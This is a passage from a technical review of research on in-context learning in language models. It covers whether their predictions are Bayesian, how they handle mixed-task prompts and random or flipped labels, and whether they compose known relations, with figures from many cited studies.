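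Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. The data were coin tosses, draws from a normal distribution, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. When given 50 coin tosses and asked to generate the next 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 generated tosses. On one set of normally distributed data, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did so on the patient texts.

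Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The long runs of coin tosses are the weakest part of the case because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a model has more chances to lapse in a longer run. If it has a small probability p of lapsing at each step, for example by ceasing to treat the data as coin tosses, the probability of at least one lapse in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.01, this probability is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The deviations on normal data and patient texts came from runs of 40 or 50 steps and are harder to dismiss. Further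 training to follow instructions may partly explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model.

The tests exclude only a Bayesian learner that treats the observations as exchangeable. A learner whose prior includes texts in which order matters can follow Bayes' rule and still respond to order, as most readers would if a list of capitals changed to currencies halfway through. Xie and colleagues' own model is like this, since its hidden Markov process treats a prompt as one continuous document. But if a Bayesian account can explain any effect of order by changing the prior, it no longer predicts much. And for data that a user knows to be exchangeable, the drift is an error whatever its cause.

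### Approximately Bayesian predictions

Later work examined how large the deviations are and how long they last. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, where they could read each option's probability directly from the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same commonsense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in its context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt already contained five answers sampled from the model in the usual way, most of the early drift disappeared.

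Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't establish it. Their prompts also contain no demonstrations of a relation. The experiment does show that a violation can be confined to the start of a sequence. Few-shot prompts often contain five examples or fewer, so such a violation could still affect them.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much these effects worsen prediction. They measure this by log loss, −log₂ of the probability a model gave to what came next. They show that, for data from a Bayesian reference process, the model's average extra loss over the reference equals the KL divergence between the reference's predictions and the model's. They also separate out the loss from using a single arbitrary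 order, which a user could avoid by averaging the predictions over many orders.

After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' predictions were mixed with 1% uniform guessing before scoring, which limits extreme losses but means the scored predictions aren't exactly the models' own.

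After 256 symbols, nearly any sensible method will have learned the frequencies, so short sequences are more informative. Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a predictor that repeats the frequencies so far, which gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. After 16 observations, this still affected 75% of the sequences with several possible symbols. The language models gave unseen symbols some probability and were closer to the Bayesian predictions, most clearly on short sequences. But the frequency predictor is a weak baseline, because adding one to every count before computing the frequencies removes the zeros and gives the exact Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. Symbol predictions therefore can't show whether a model maintains a posterior or keeps a smoothed count. Estimating a frequency is also a different problem from choosing between "capital of"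 and "currency of".

### How evidence adds up over many examples

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied a choice between two alternatives, which is closer to the country problem. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of a personality it doesn't normally display. Each demonstration contained a question about whether the model would say a certain statement, followed by the yes or no answer that, for instance, a psychopath would give. As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's probability of answering a new question in character stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off.

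They combined the demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Their equation for the combined effect is

log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log odds of the target concept c (the psychopath) against its absence, given the prompt x. N is the number of demonstrations and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the prior log odds, a is the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α is a discount on additional examples. Without steering, the same equation fits the odds of capital against currency in the worked posterior if every demonstration is like "Turkey → Ankara". In that case, b is log 6, γ is log 90 and α is zero.

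With α above zero, each further demonstration adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, a hundred demonstrations would carry ten times the evidence of one, not a hundred times. The equation also predicts how many demonstrations it takes to reach even odds:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If γ = 1, α = 0.5 and the prior log odds are b = −5 (odds of about 1 to 148), the model needs 25 demonstrations. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces this to 16.

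Bigelow and colleagues estimated a, b, γ and α from part of their data and used them to predict the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out. Predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 over five personality datasets, and the correlation was 0.97 for the number of demonstrations at the crossover. The results were similar when they permuted the labels in a sentiment task, so that the model had to learn, for instance, to call positive sentences negative.

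The impressive fit supports Bayesian updating less firmly than the correlations suggest. Bayes' rule with independent demonstrations requires the discount α to be zero. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier measurements had shown that predictions improve with context as a power law, so it describes the models' behaviour but doesn't follow from the theory. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which hide any effect of order. The equation by itself doesn't establish that steering changes the prior, because a constant added to the log odds could equally represent extra evidence. They argue that steering changes the prior because it acts in the same way whatever the input.

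The additivity is more informative, because steering could instead have multiplied the effect of the demonstrations or replaced it. The pattern held at moderate steering strengths but broke at high ones, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. Bigelow and colleagues considered only a concept and its absence, whereas the country prompt has at least three candidate relations. Their equation also counts only demonstrations that agree with each other.

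### Prompts that mix two relations

Conflicting demonstrations are a strong test of the idea that a model infers one task per prompt. Suppose a prompt mixes currencies with capitals that, like Ankara, are not their country's largest city, which makes "largest city of" an unlikely relation. An ideal learner that assumes a single relation produced the whole prompt multiplies the odds of capital over currency by 90 for each capital and divides them by 90 for each currency. With five of each, the odds return to the prior of 6:1. A sixth capital would move them to 540:1, and a sixth currency instead would move them to 1:15. Such a learner should therefore respond very little to the length of a balanced prompt but strongly to one extra example.

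*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts that mixed demonstrations of different tasks. In one set, the inputs were country names, and the tasks were to name the capital, name the continent, or write the country's name in capital letters. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations of each task in random order, followed by a query. The researchers then computed the probability the model gave to each task's answer to that query.

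GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks, in this set and three others. These probabilities were rarely equal. GPT-3.5, for example, gave the capital a much higher probability than the other answers. In one prompt that mixed four ways of writing the sum of two numbers, the answers had probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22.

A model that returns to its prior can give tasks unequal shares of probability even when the prompt has equal numbers of examples of each. GPT-3.5's preference for capitals is therefore consistent with the one-task account, since the model may have had a strong prior for capitals. A preference could also arise if the model recognises every task but performs some of them badly. In a set of tasks about the letters of a word, all the models gave almost no probability to the answers that required the last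 letter.

Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 of 86 million parameters from scratch on strings of eight different characters. Each of eight tasks was to return the character at one position, and every training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed examples of the tasks for the second and sixth characters in varying proportions. The probabilities of the two answers roughly followed these proportions, and both were near 0.5 when half of the examples came from each task. The same happened with a model trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9.

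The model's outputs changed gradually as the mix of examples in the prompt shifted from one task to another, whereas a single-task posterior that allows even a tiny chance of error would switch abruptly as one task gained the majority. A strict Bayesian could reply that a task never gives a wrong answer in these training data, so a mixed prompt has zero probability under every task and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior for it. On that reading, the result shows how the network extrapolates beyond its training data.

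The outputs of large pretrained models also change gradually. When Xiong and colleagues varied the proportions of examples from two copying tasks or two translation tasks in prompts for Llama-3 8B, the model's output probabilities changed with the proportions. Among Qwen-1.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones matched the proportions of six arithmetic tasks more closely. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that, in prompts combining examples of two simple tasks with examples of their composition, adding examples of one simple task made its answers more frequent and those of the other tasks rarer. Any account of evidence would predict a shift in that direction, but the smoothness of the change in Xiong and colleagues' data favours an account in which output probabilities follow the task proportions.

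### How a transformer could produce the mixture

Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer with K attention heads per layer can carry out K tasks at once. Their construction applies every task to every demonstration and compares each result with the given answer. It records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and averages these scores for each task over the demonstrations. It then applies every task to the query and weights each answer by its task's average.

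This procedure counts matches, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and the difference affects ordinary prompts as well as mixed ones. In "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Turkey → Ankara", "capital of" matches all three demonstrations and "largest city of" matches two. The construction would therefore weight their answers 3 to 2, while the posterior odds in the worked example are 180 to 1. A model that counted matches would handle mixtures well but would be slow to discount a relation that one demonstration had ruled out. The proof shows that suitable model weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

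For evidence from inside a pretrained model, Xiong and colleagues turned to task vectors, the activations that Hendel and colleagues had found to encode the current task. In Llama-3 8B, vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the individual tasks, roughly where the proportions would place them. They then inserted an artificial blend of two vectors,

V = λ·V₁ + (1 − λ)·V₂

into the model while it processed a query without demonstrations. The model gave probability to both answers, and λ shifted the balance. But irrelevant answers received more probability than they did with real mixed prompts, and the balance followed λ less evenly. Blending vectors is therefore enough to produce a mixture of answers, but it doesn't fully explain what the model does with a mixed prompt.

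Other attempts to read several tasks from a model's activations have had little success. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into short verbal descriptions of what the model is trying to do. The descriptions named at least one candidate rule more than 25% of the time on only two of five kinds of mixed prompt, and they almost never listed all the candidates. The method may miss some candidates because it has to compress an internal state into a phrase, so these results are weak evidence that the unnamed candidates are absent from the activations.

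The mixture is also short-lived. Xiong and colleagues note that once a model has produced the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with only one task. For example, a model that has begun to write "Nairobi" is unlikely to go on to name the continent.

### One relation per prompt, or a mixture of relations

A model whose outputs follow the proportions of examples could still be Bayesian. It might assume that the relation is drawn anew for each demonstration, and estimate how often each relation occurs (the mixture weights) rather than infer which one produced the whole prompt.

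D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied such a problem with artificial sequences. For each new token, the generator picks one of the last m positions, choosing position g with probability λ_g, and then draws the token from a fixed table π according to the token at that position. The table is the same for all sequences, so a transformer can store it in its weights. The weights λ differ from sequence to sequence, and the model has to infer them from the context. The best possible prediction is

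p(next token = j | sequence) = Σ over g of E[λ_g | sequence] · π(token g positions back, j)

It has the same shape as the mixture formula, with the expected value of a mixture weight where the probability of a task stood. Computing that expected value exactly is intractable. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore propose an approximation, one step of an optimisation method called mirror descent. It starts from equal weights and asks of every token in the sequence how much credit each earlier position deserves for it:

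γ(g) = π(token g positions back, this token) / Σ over h of π(token h positions back, this token)

The method averages the credits over the sequence, multiplies them by a constant, and converts them into weights that sum to one. A simplified three-layer transformer can do this exactly. Its first layer computes the credits, the second averages them, and the third uses the result as its attention weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained transformers from scratch and found that the models' predictions and attention patterns closely matched this construction. The deeper transformers they trained performed about as well as several steps of the method.

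The hidden variable here is a position in the sequence rather than a relation such as "capital of", so applying the construction to country prompts is an analogy. In that analogy, nearly all the credit from "Turkey → Ankara" goes to capital, while the credit from "France → Paris" splits evenly between capital and largest city. Because the construction averages credits, doubling the number of examples in the same proportions does not change the weights.

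The table shows that the two hypotheses give very different probabilities for capital rather than currency. The middle column uses the worked example's 6:1 prior. The right-hand column assumes that all mixture weights are equally likely beforehand and that each example clearly shows its relation, so the expected weight of capital is (number of capitals + 1)/(number of examples + 2).

| Examples in the prompt | One relation for the whole prompt | Relation drawn anew for each example |
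|---|---|---|
| 5 capitals, 5 currencies | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 6 capitals, 5 currencies | 0.998 | 0.54 |
| 5 capitals, 6 currencies | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 15 capitals, 5 currencies | above 0.999 | 0.73 |

The gradual changes in the small GPT-2 and in Llama-3 8B look much more like the right-hand column, but GPT-3.5's strong preference for capitals does not. A learner of mixture weights can start with a bias, but the bias should fade as examples accumulate. To give capital a weight of 0.8 after 20 examples of each of two relations, the learner would need a prior equivalent to having already seen at least 60 examples of capitals. It seems more natural to explain the preference by a difference in how easily the model executes the tasks, or by a posterior over single relations that still depends on the prior.

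The small GPT-2 also fits the mixture account less well than its outputs suggest. Each training prompt contained only one task, so an ideal learner would have had no reason to assume that tasks could mix. The proportions in its outputs probably owe more to the architecture. Attention averages over positions, so a head that collects information about the task from every demonstration will tend to pass on the proportions, whether or not they are the right thing to infer. A model that averages this way could still compute a posterior, because later layers can transform the average, and in some small transformers internal coefficients do track the probability of each task.

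## Recognising, learning and composing tasks

A task posterior can assign probability only to tasks that had some in the prior. The worked example allowed three relations, so no list of demonstrations could have moved probability to a fourth. Xie and colleagues' small transformer showed this limit when it had to complete prompts from concepts missing from its training text. Large language models are trained on far more tasks, but they also handle many prompts that are unlikely to appear in any training text. Researchers disagree about how they do this.

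### Three hypotheses

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, sort the competing theories into three hypotheses. Under task selection, the model picks a task it saw in pretraining, and the demonstrations only indicate which one. Under meta-learning, pretraining gave the model a general learning procedure, such as a form of regression. The model can learn tasks it has never seen by running this procedure on the demonstrations. Under structured task selection, the model combines tasks from pretraining into a chain that may itself be new.

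Any large model has seen "capital of" in training. It is less likely to have seen the rule behind this prompt:

> Mount Fuji → Tokyo, Machu Picchu → Lima, Fort Jesus →

The rule is to find the landmark's country and then that country's capital. The answer is Nairobi, although Fort Jesus stands in Mombasa. A model that can only select whole tasks would need to have seen "capital of the country that contains this landmark", whereas a model that composes tasks needs only the two parts. Li and colleagues define a composed task by summing over the possible intermediate answers z:

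p(answer | query) = Σ over z of p(answer | z, second task) · p(z | query, first task)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Fort Jesus being in Kenya and 0.1 to it being in Tanzania, and knows both countries' capitals, then composing the two tasks gives a probability of 0.9 for Nairobi and 0.1 for Dodoma.

The hypotheses differ on where the task posterior is reliable. Under task selection, it is reliable only for tasks seen in training. Structured task selection extends this to every chain of those tasks, and meta-learning extends it to at least some tasks that are neither seen in training nor chains of seen tasks. Li and colleagues credit the theory behind composition to Hahn and Goyal, who argued in 2023 that models learn to compose tasks because language has a compositional structure.

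### The argument from random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence for task selection in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 demonstrations of a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, so a glowing review could be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model in two ways, to predict the label from the input and to predict the input from each possible label, so the paper counts 12 models.

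For nearly all the models, random labels lowered the score by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit they had gained from correct demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points in classification.

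Min and colleagues reasoned that a model that learned the pairing of inputs and labels from the demonstrations would do badly when the pairings were wrong. The models did not do badly, so they must have learned the correct pairings in pretraining. The demonstrations still helped by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the format. Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks at test time if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they do learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the labels and the format.

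The country prompt shows why the result is less strange than it sounds. In "Japan → Lima, Peru → Tokyo, Kenya →", both pairs are wrong, but most readers would still guess that the answer should be a capital, because a list of countries and a list of capitals are enough to suggest the relation. The lists would not distinguish it from "capital of a neighbouring country", whose answers are also capitals. Similarly, a list of sentiment labels looks the same whether "positive" has its usual meaning or the opposite one. Min and colleagues' models could do well by assuming the usual meaning because the tests scored them on it.

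### Recognition and learning as separate abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, dispute the claim that random labels barely hurt, at least as a general statement. They distinguish task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations. A model that only recognises tasks makes no use of the pairing, so its predictions satisfy

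p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the right, the model has the inputs and the labels as two separate collections and doesn't know which label belongs to which input.

They measured the two abilities on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested recognition with random labels. To test learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, removed all wording that described the task, and drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for each prompt. They needed new assignments because even "0" had a negative connotation for the models.

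Recognition hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations. Small models did about equally badly with arbitrary labels however many demonstrations they had, while the largest models with 32 demonstrations did far better with consistent arbitrary labels than with random natural ones. With arbitrary labels, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 demonstrations to match their scores with ordinary correct labels. Most of Min and colleagues' tests used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Under those conditions, Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap between correct and random labels.

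Neither measure fully isolates the ability it is meant to test. Random labels mislead a model that learns from the pairings of texts and labels, so a large model could get better at recognising tasks while its score with random labels stays flat. Scores with arbitrary labels may reflect recognition as well as learning, because the model can still read the texts. It might recognise from the reviews alone that the task concerns sentiment, and learn only which symbol stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining.

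The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining. They found that the abilities compete and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. The researchers also used adaptive weights to combine two small models, which together outperformed a single model more than twice their size.

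### Flipped labels

Results with random labels also don't show that a model is unable to learn from the pairings. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance and half are reversed. The evidence roughly cancels, as it does in a prompt with equal numbers of capitals and currencies, so even a good learner's score would barely drop. Testing whether a model can learn from pairings requires labels that are consistently wrong.

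Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on several model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers by the original labels, so a model that fully followed the reversed labels would score near zero. The score of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. Small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

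Scale is only part of the explanation, however. The original GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but with reversed labels its accuracy fell to the level of guessing and not below it, so Wei and colleagues classed it as a small model. Instruction training also matters. A PaLM model dropped to 31% with reversed labels, whereas the versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never dropped below guessing. Those versions were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest. Wei and colleagues interpret this to mean that instruction training makes models better at learning new mappings but increases their reliance on familiar meanings even more. But text-davinci-002 had also received instruction training, and it reversed its answers more readily than any PaLM model, so the effect may depend on how the training is done.

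### What accuracy conceals

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, object to how Min and colleagues measured the effect. Accuracy depends only on which label the model gives the highest probability. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but the log likelihood (the logarithm of that probability) drops by about 0.4. Kossen and colleagues therefore measured log likelihood on nine tasks for models from the LLaMA and Falcon families, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the context.

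Random labels almost always made predictions worse on tasks that the model could do at all. For LLaMA-2-70B, the most capable model they tested, log likelihood fell by 0.04 to 0.80, depending on the task. Besides the choice of measure, they give three reasons why the earlier study missed this. It mostly used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm when there are more. Only one of its models had over 20 billion parameters. Some of its models may also have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so they had little room to get worse.

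They also built a task that no model could have seen, in which the model had to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing and improved with more demonstrations. The models may well have learned in training what identifying an author involves, but they couldn't have learned there how these two people write. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that demonstrations only point to a stored mapping.

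Kossen and colleagues disagree with Wei and colleagues about reversed labels. In their tests, smaller models could also learn reversed labels to some extent, and larger ones never fully overcame their original bias towards the usual labels. The models' confidence in their predictions levelled off at a lower level with reversed labels than with the usual ones. The models learned arbitrary labels, such as A and B, faster than reversed labels but more slowly than the usual ones.

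Studies of large models disagree partly because they measure different things. Wei and colleagues counted how often a model gave the reversed answer, while Kossen and colleagues measured how sure it was, and a model can give the reversed answer most of the time and still be less sure of it. The disagreement about small models is harder to settle. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels because familiar words act as anchors, and it cites work in which even hundreds of examples did not reliably help them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported that every model it tested, including models with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. However, that study looked for improvement over having no examples, which is a much lower bar than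 adopting the reversed task completely.

### Altered answers and altered inputs

These replies leave open how models learn new mappings. Li and colleagues tried to decide among the three hypotheses with two experiments on LLaMA-2 models, using two datasets of reviews and one of news articles.

In the first experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the answers "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary fragments of the dummy text *Lorem ipsum*, such as "por" and "Ne", so the task was almost certainly absent from the training data. With few demonstrations, LLaMA-2-70B scored close to chance. With more, its F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, rose above 80%. On two of the three datasets, it matched its score with ordinary labels. A model that could only select from tasks seen in training should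 have stayed near chance, so they reject task selection as the explanation.

In the second, they kept the answers but used a fixed scheme to replace tokens in the rest of the text, including the template words "Review" and "Sentiment". LLaMA-2-70B performed near or below chance, even with as many demonstrations as its context could hold. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, reached about 50% using only the token counts from the same demonstrations, compared with 41% for guessing. Li and colleagues argue that a general learning procedure should do about equally well on both altered tasks, because each is the original task under a consistent substitution. They rejected meta-learning because the model's performance on the two differed so much.

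The rejection of task selection is sound for the simple version, in which the model can only retrieve a complete mapping, but the rejection of meta-learning is less convincing. The two altered tasks are equally hard only for a learner that treats every token as an arbitrary symbol. A learning procedure inside a language model would more plausibly work on the model's understanding of the text. It could still tell a good review from a bad one when the answers were altered, and would only have to learn two new labels, whereas altered inputs would force it to relearn English vocabulary from a few dozen reviews. The regression, which had no knowledge of English words to begin with, scored only nine points above chance. The shortfall to explain is therefore those nine points, and the larger gap between 80% and chance mostly reflects how much the model's knowledge of words helps it.

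### Whether altered inputs are readable

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, altered inputs less drastically, replacing only part of the vocabulary, and compared two kinds of substitution. In a reversible cipher, a word always has the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" throughout. In an irreversible one, each occurrence of a word gets a new random replacement. The same words change in both, so the texts look about equally garbled, but only the reversible cipher contains a pattern to learn.

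With 20 demonstrations and a cipher that covered 60% of the vocabulary, Llama-3.1-8B classified Amazon reviews with 72.3% accuracy when the cipher was reversible and 64.7% when it was not. With 50 demonstrations, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.1 points. The gap was smaller on most other combinations of model and dataset, and close to zero on a test of what pronouns refer to. It was no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters than for the one with 8 billion.

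So models can learn something from consistently altered inputs, which Li and colleagues' experiment seemed to rule out. The models may not be deciphering the words, though. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model can associate it with the positive label without working out that it stands for "love". The logistic regression worked the same way. Fang and colleagues made such associations easier to learn by choosing demonstrations that contained the altered words of the test review. They also found that the task became almost unsolvable under either cipher when nearly the whole vocabulary was replaced. Li and colleagues had altered their inputs about as thoroughly, so unreadable text is a likely reason for their result.

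Li and colleagues also argued against one meta-learning theory, that models carry out linear regression by gradient descent. They asked LLaMA-2-70B to map category names to random tokens, with the correct pair always among the 32 demonstrations. A linear regression learned nearly all of these mappings. The language model scored 92.7% on the two labels for reviews but only 59.8% on the 14 categories of DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. Its scores on individual mappings did not correlate with the regression's, but the regression averaged 99.9% on DBPedia, so its scores there varied too little to correlate with anything. The difference in average scores is better evidence, though only against this particular learning procedure.

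### The evidence for composition

After rejecting two hypotheses, Li and colleagues tested a third, that a model handles altered answers in two steps, first classifying the review as positive and then mapping "positive" to "por". If so, mappings that are hard to learn on their own should also be hard to learn as part of the full task. Across 500 random mappings, scores on the mapping alone and on the full task had correlations of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the dataset. These correlations are statistically significant but modest, accounting for only 12% to 18% of the variation. They could also arise without composition, if some tokens are hard for the model to produce in any prompt.

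If models compose tasks from parts they already know, familiar mappings should also be easier for them than random ones. The table gives LLaMA-2-70B's F1 scores for mapping category names to other words.

| Mapping | Reviews (2 labels) | News (4 labels) | DBPedia (14 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 93.2 | 93.8 | 59.8 |
| Antonym | 97.0 | 99.9 | 84.5 |
| Keyword | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
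| Synonym | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 |

The difference on DBPedia is large, and prior knowledge evidently helps, but it is less clear that it helps through composition. A model that only looks up the pair in the prompt would also do better on "company → firm" than on "company → por", because the first two words are already associated.

The random mappings pose a problem for the hypothesis because the model learned many of them, yet they don't seem to be made of known tasks. Li and colleagues respond that taking synonyms repeatedly can turn a word into almost any other. They turned "positive" into "tang" and "negative" into "or" this way, and the model still learned such mappings with scores above 90%. But random tokens already gave 93.2% for two labels, so the chain of synonyms isn't needed to explain this result. The response also weakens the hypothesis, because if any pairing of words can count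 as a composition of known tasks, little that a model could learn would contradict it.

Li and colleagues tested only LLaMA-2 and acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. A mixed account, in which the model retrieves the classification from pretraining and learns the new labels from the prompt, fits their data at least as well as pure composition does. Gao and Gao's circuit for "foo" and "bar" labels works this way.

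### Composing relations that the model knows

Prompts such as the one with Fort Jesus test composition more directly, because both steps are familiar and an experimenter can look for the intermediate answer. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B prompts that paired a city, university or landmark with the capital or telephone code of its country, without naming the country. The model needed more demonstrations than it did for a single step, but reached high accuracy with 20.

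To find out whether the model identified the country as an intermediate step, the researchers copied the output of a few attention heads from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt pairs universities with telephone codes and ends with a Swiss university, and the second pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham. If the copied activations represent Switzerland, the second prompt should yield Bern, which isn't the correct answer to either prompt. In this type of test, the capital of the first prompt's country rose into the model's ten most probable answers at least 73% of the time, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands, and became the top answer in more than 40% of cases. These results would be unexpected if the model had stored "city to capital of its country" as one indivisible relation.

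With only two demonstrations the effect was weak, although the activations already distinguished somewhat between countries. The model seems to identify the country early but needs more demonstrations before it uses it. Gemma-2-2B showed a weaker version of the same pattern and was much less accurate.

Models don't always compute the intermediate answer when completing other two-step relations. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined 18 tasks with ten demonstrations each, including landmark to capital and film to the director's year of birth. They decoded Llama-3-3B's activations into words at each layer. When the model translated the antonym of an English word into Spanish, the English antonym appeared at an earlier layer than the Spanish word. When it gave a director's year of birth, the director's name never appeared. The model tended to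 skip the intermediate answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives approximately the answer's representation. A correct answer to a composite prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model combined two relations, since it may have treated the whole as a single relation.

Models can also fail to combine two steps that they can do separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the queries for which a model could do each step and counted how often it failed to do both together. On four representative tasks, Llama 3 failed in 72% of cases with one billion parameters and 39% with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can reason at length before it answers, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The prompts did not name the relation, so these rates include both failures to infer it and failures to carry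 out its two steps.

### When one of the steps is new

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task in which the examples contradict what the model learned in training. In off-by-one addition, 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so the answer to 3 + 3 is 7. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the task from examples, and the best two were almost perfect with eight examples. The tests excluded any answer that had already appeared in the prompt, so the models could not have succeeded by copying.

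In off-by-one addition, Gemma-2-9B adds normally and then applies a correction, which Ye and colleagues traced to a small set of attention heads. These heads detect the difference between the expected sum and the one in the demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the model's accuracy was 86%. When the researchers replaced the output of six of these heads with what those heads output on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The same heads contributed when the model had to shift the answers to multiple-choice questions by one letter or encode letters with a simple cipher.

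This supports the mixed account, in which a known task supplies the first step and the demonstrations supply the second. The second step isn't entirely new either, because any model has seen plenty of counting. The ability also seems limited to simple corrections. In base-8 arithmetic, where 25 + 16 = 43, a model could start from the ordinary sum, 41, and adjust it, but it should do this only when a digit carries over. Gemma-2-9B found the correction but did not learn when to apply it. It failed to make the right adjustment in 84% of one kind of sum that needed it and 83% of the other, and made an unnecessary adjustment in 7% of the sums that needed none.

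Composition also depends on how the steps fit together. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) found that models combined simple tasks reasonably well when each applied to a different part of the input, and that larger models did so better. When one task had to follow another, models usually did poorly and size generally did not help. Those prompts demonstrated only the separate tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* also tested prompts that mixed examples of the simple tasks with examples of the composed task, and only the composed examples helped. The models gave roughly equal attention to both kinds of example, apparently without identifying the simple tasks as steps in the composed one. For the landmark prompt, this suggests adding more pairs like "Machu Picchu → Lima" and leaving out "Peru → Lima".

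*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a recurrent model that shows the same unevenness despite its different design. The model learned arbitrary recolouring schemes entirely from its demonstrations and applied them consistently to new sequences, which is task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense. In tests of composition, it solved all 72 tasks that combined rotating a shape with moving it to a marked position, but only 47 of 72 that combined reflecting a shape with the same move. Both sets of tasks had the same layout and number of demonstrations, so success at composing one pair of operations does not reliably predict success with another.

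## Which parts of the prompt signal the relation

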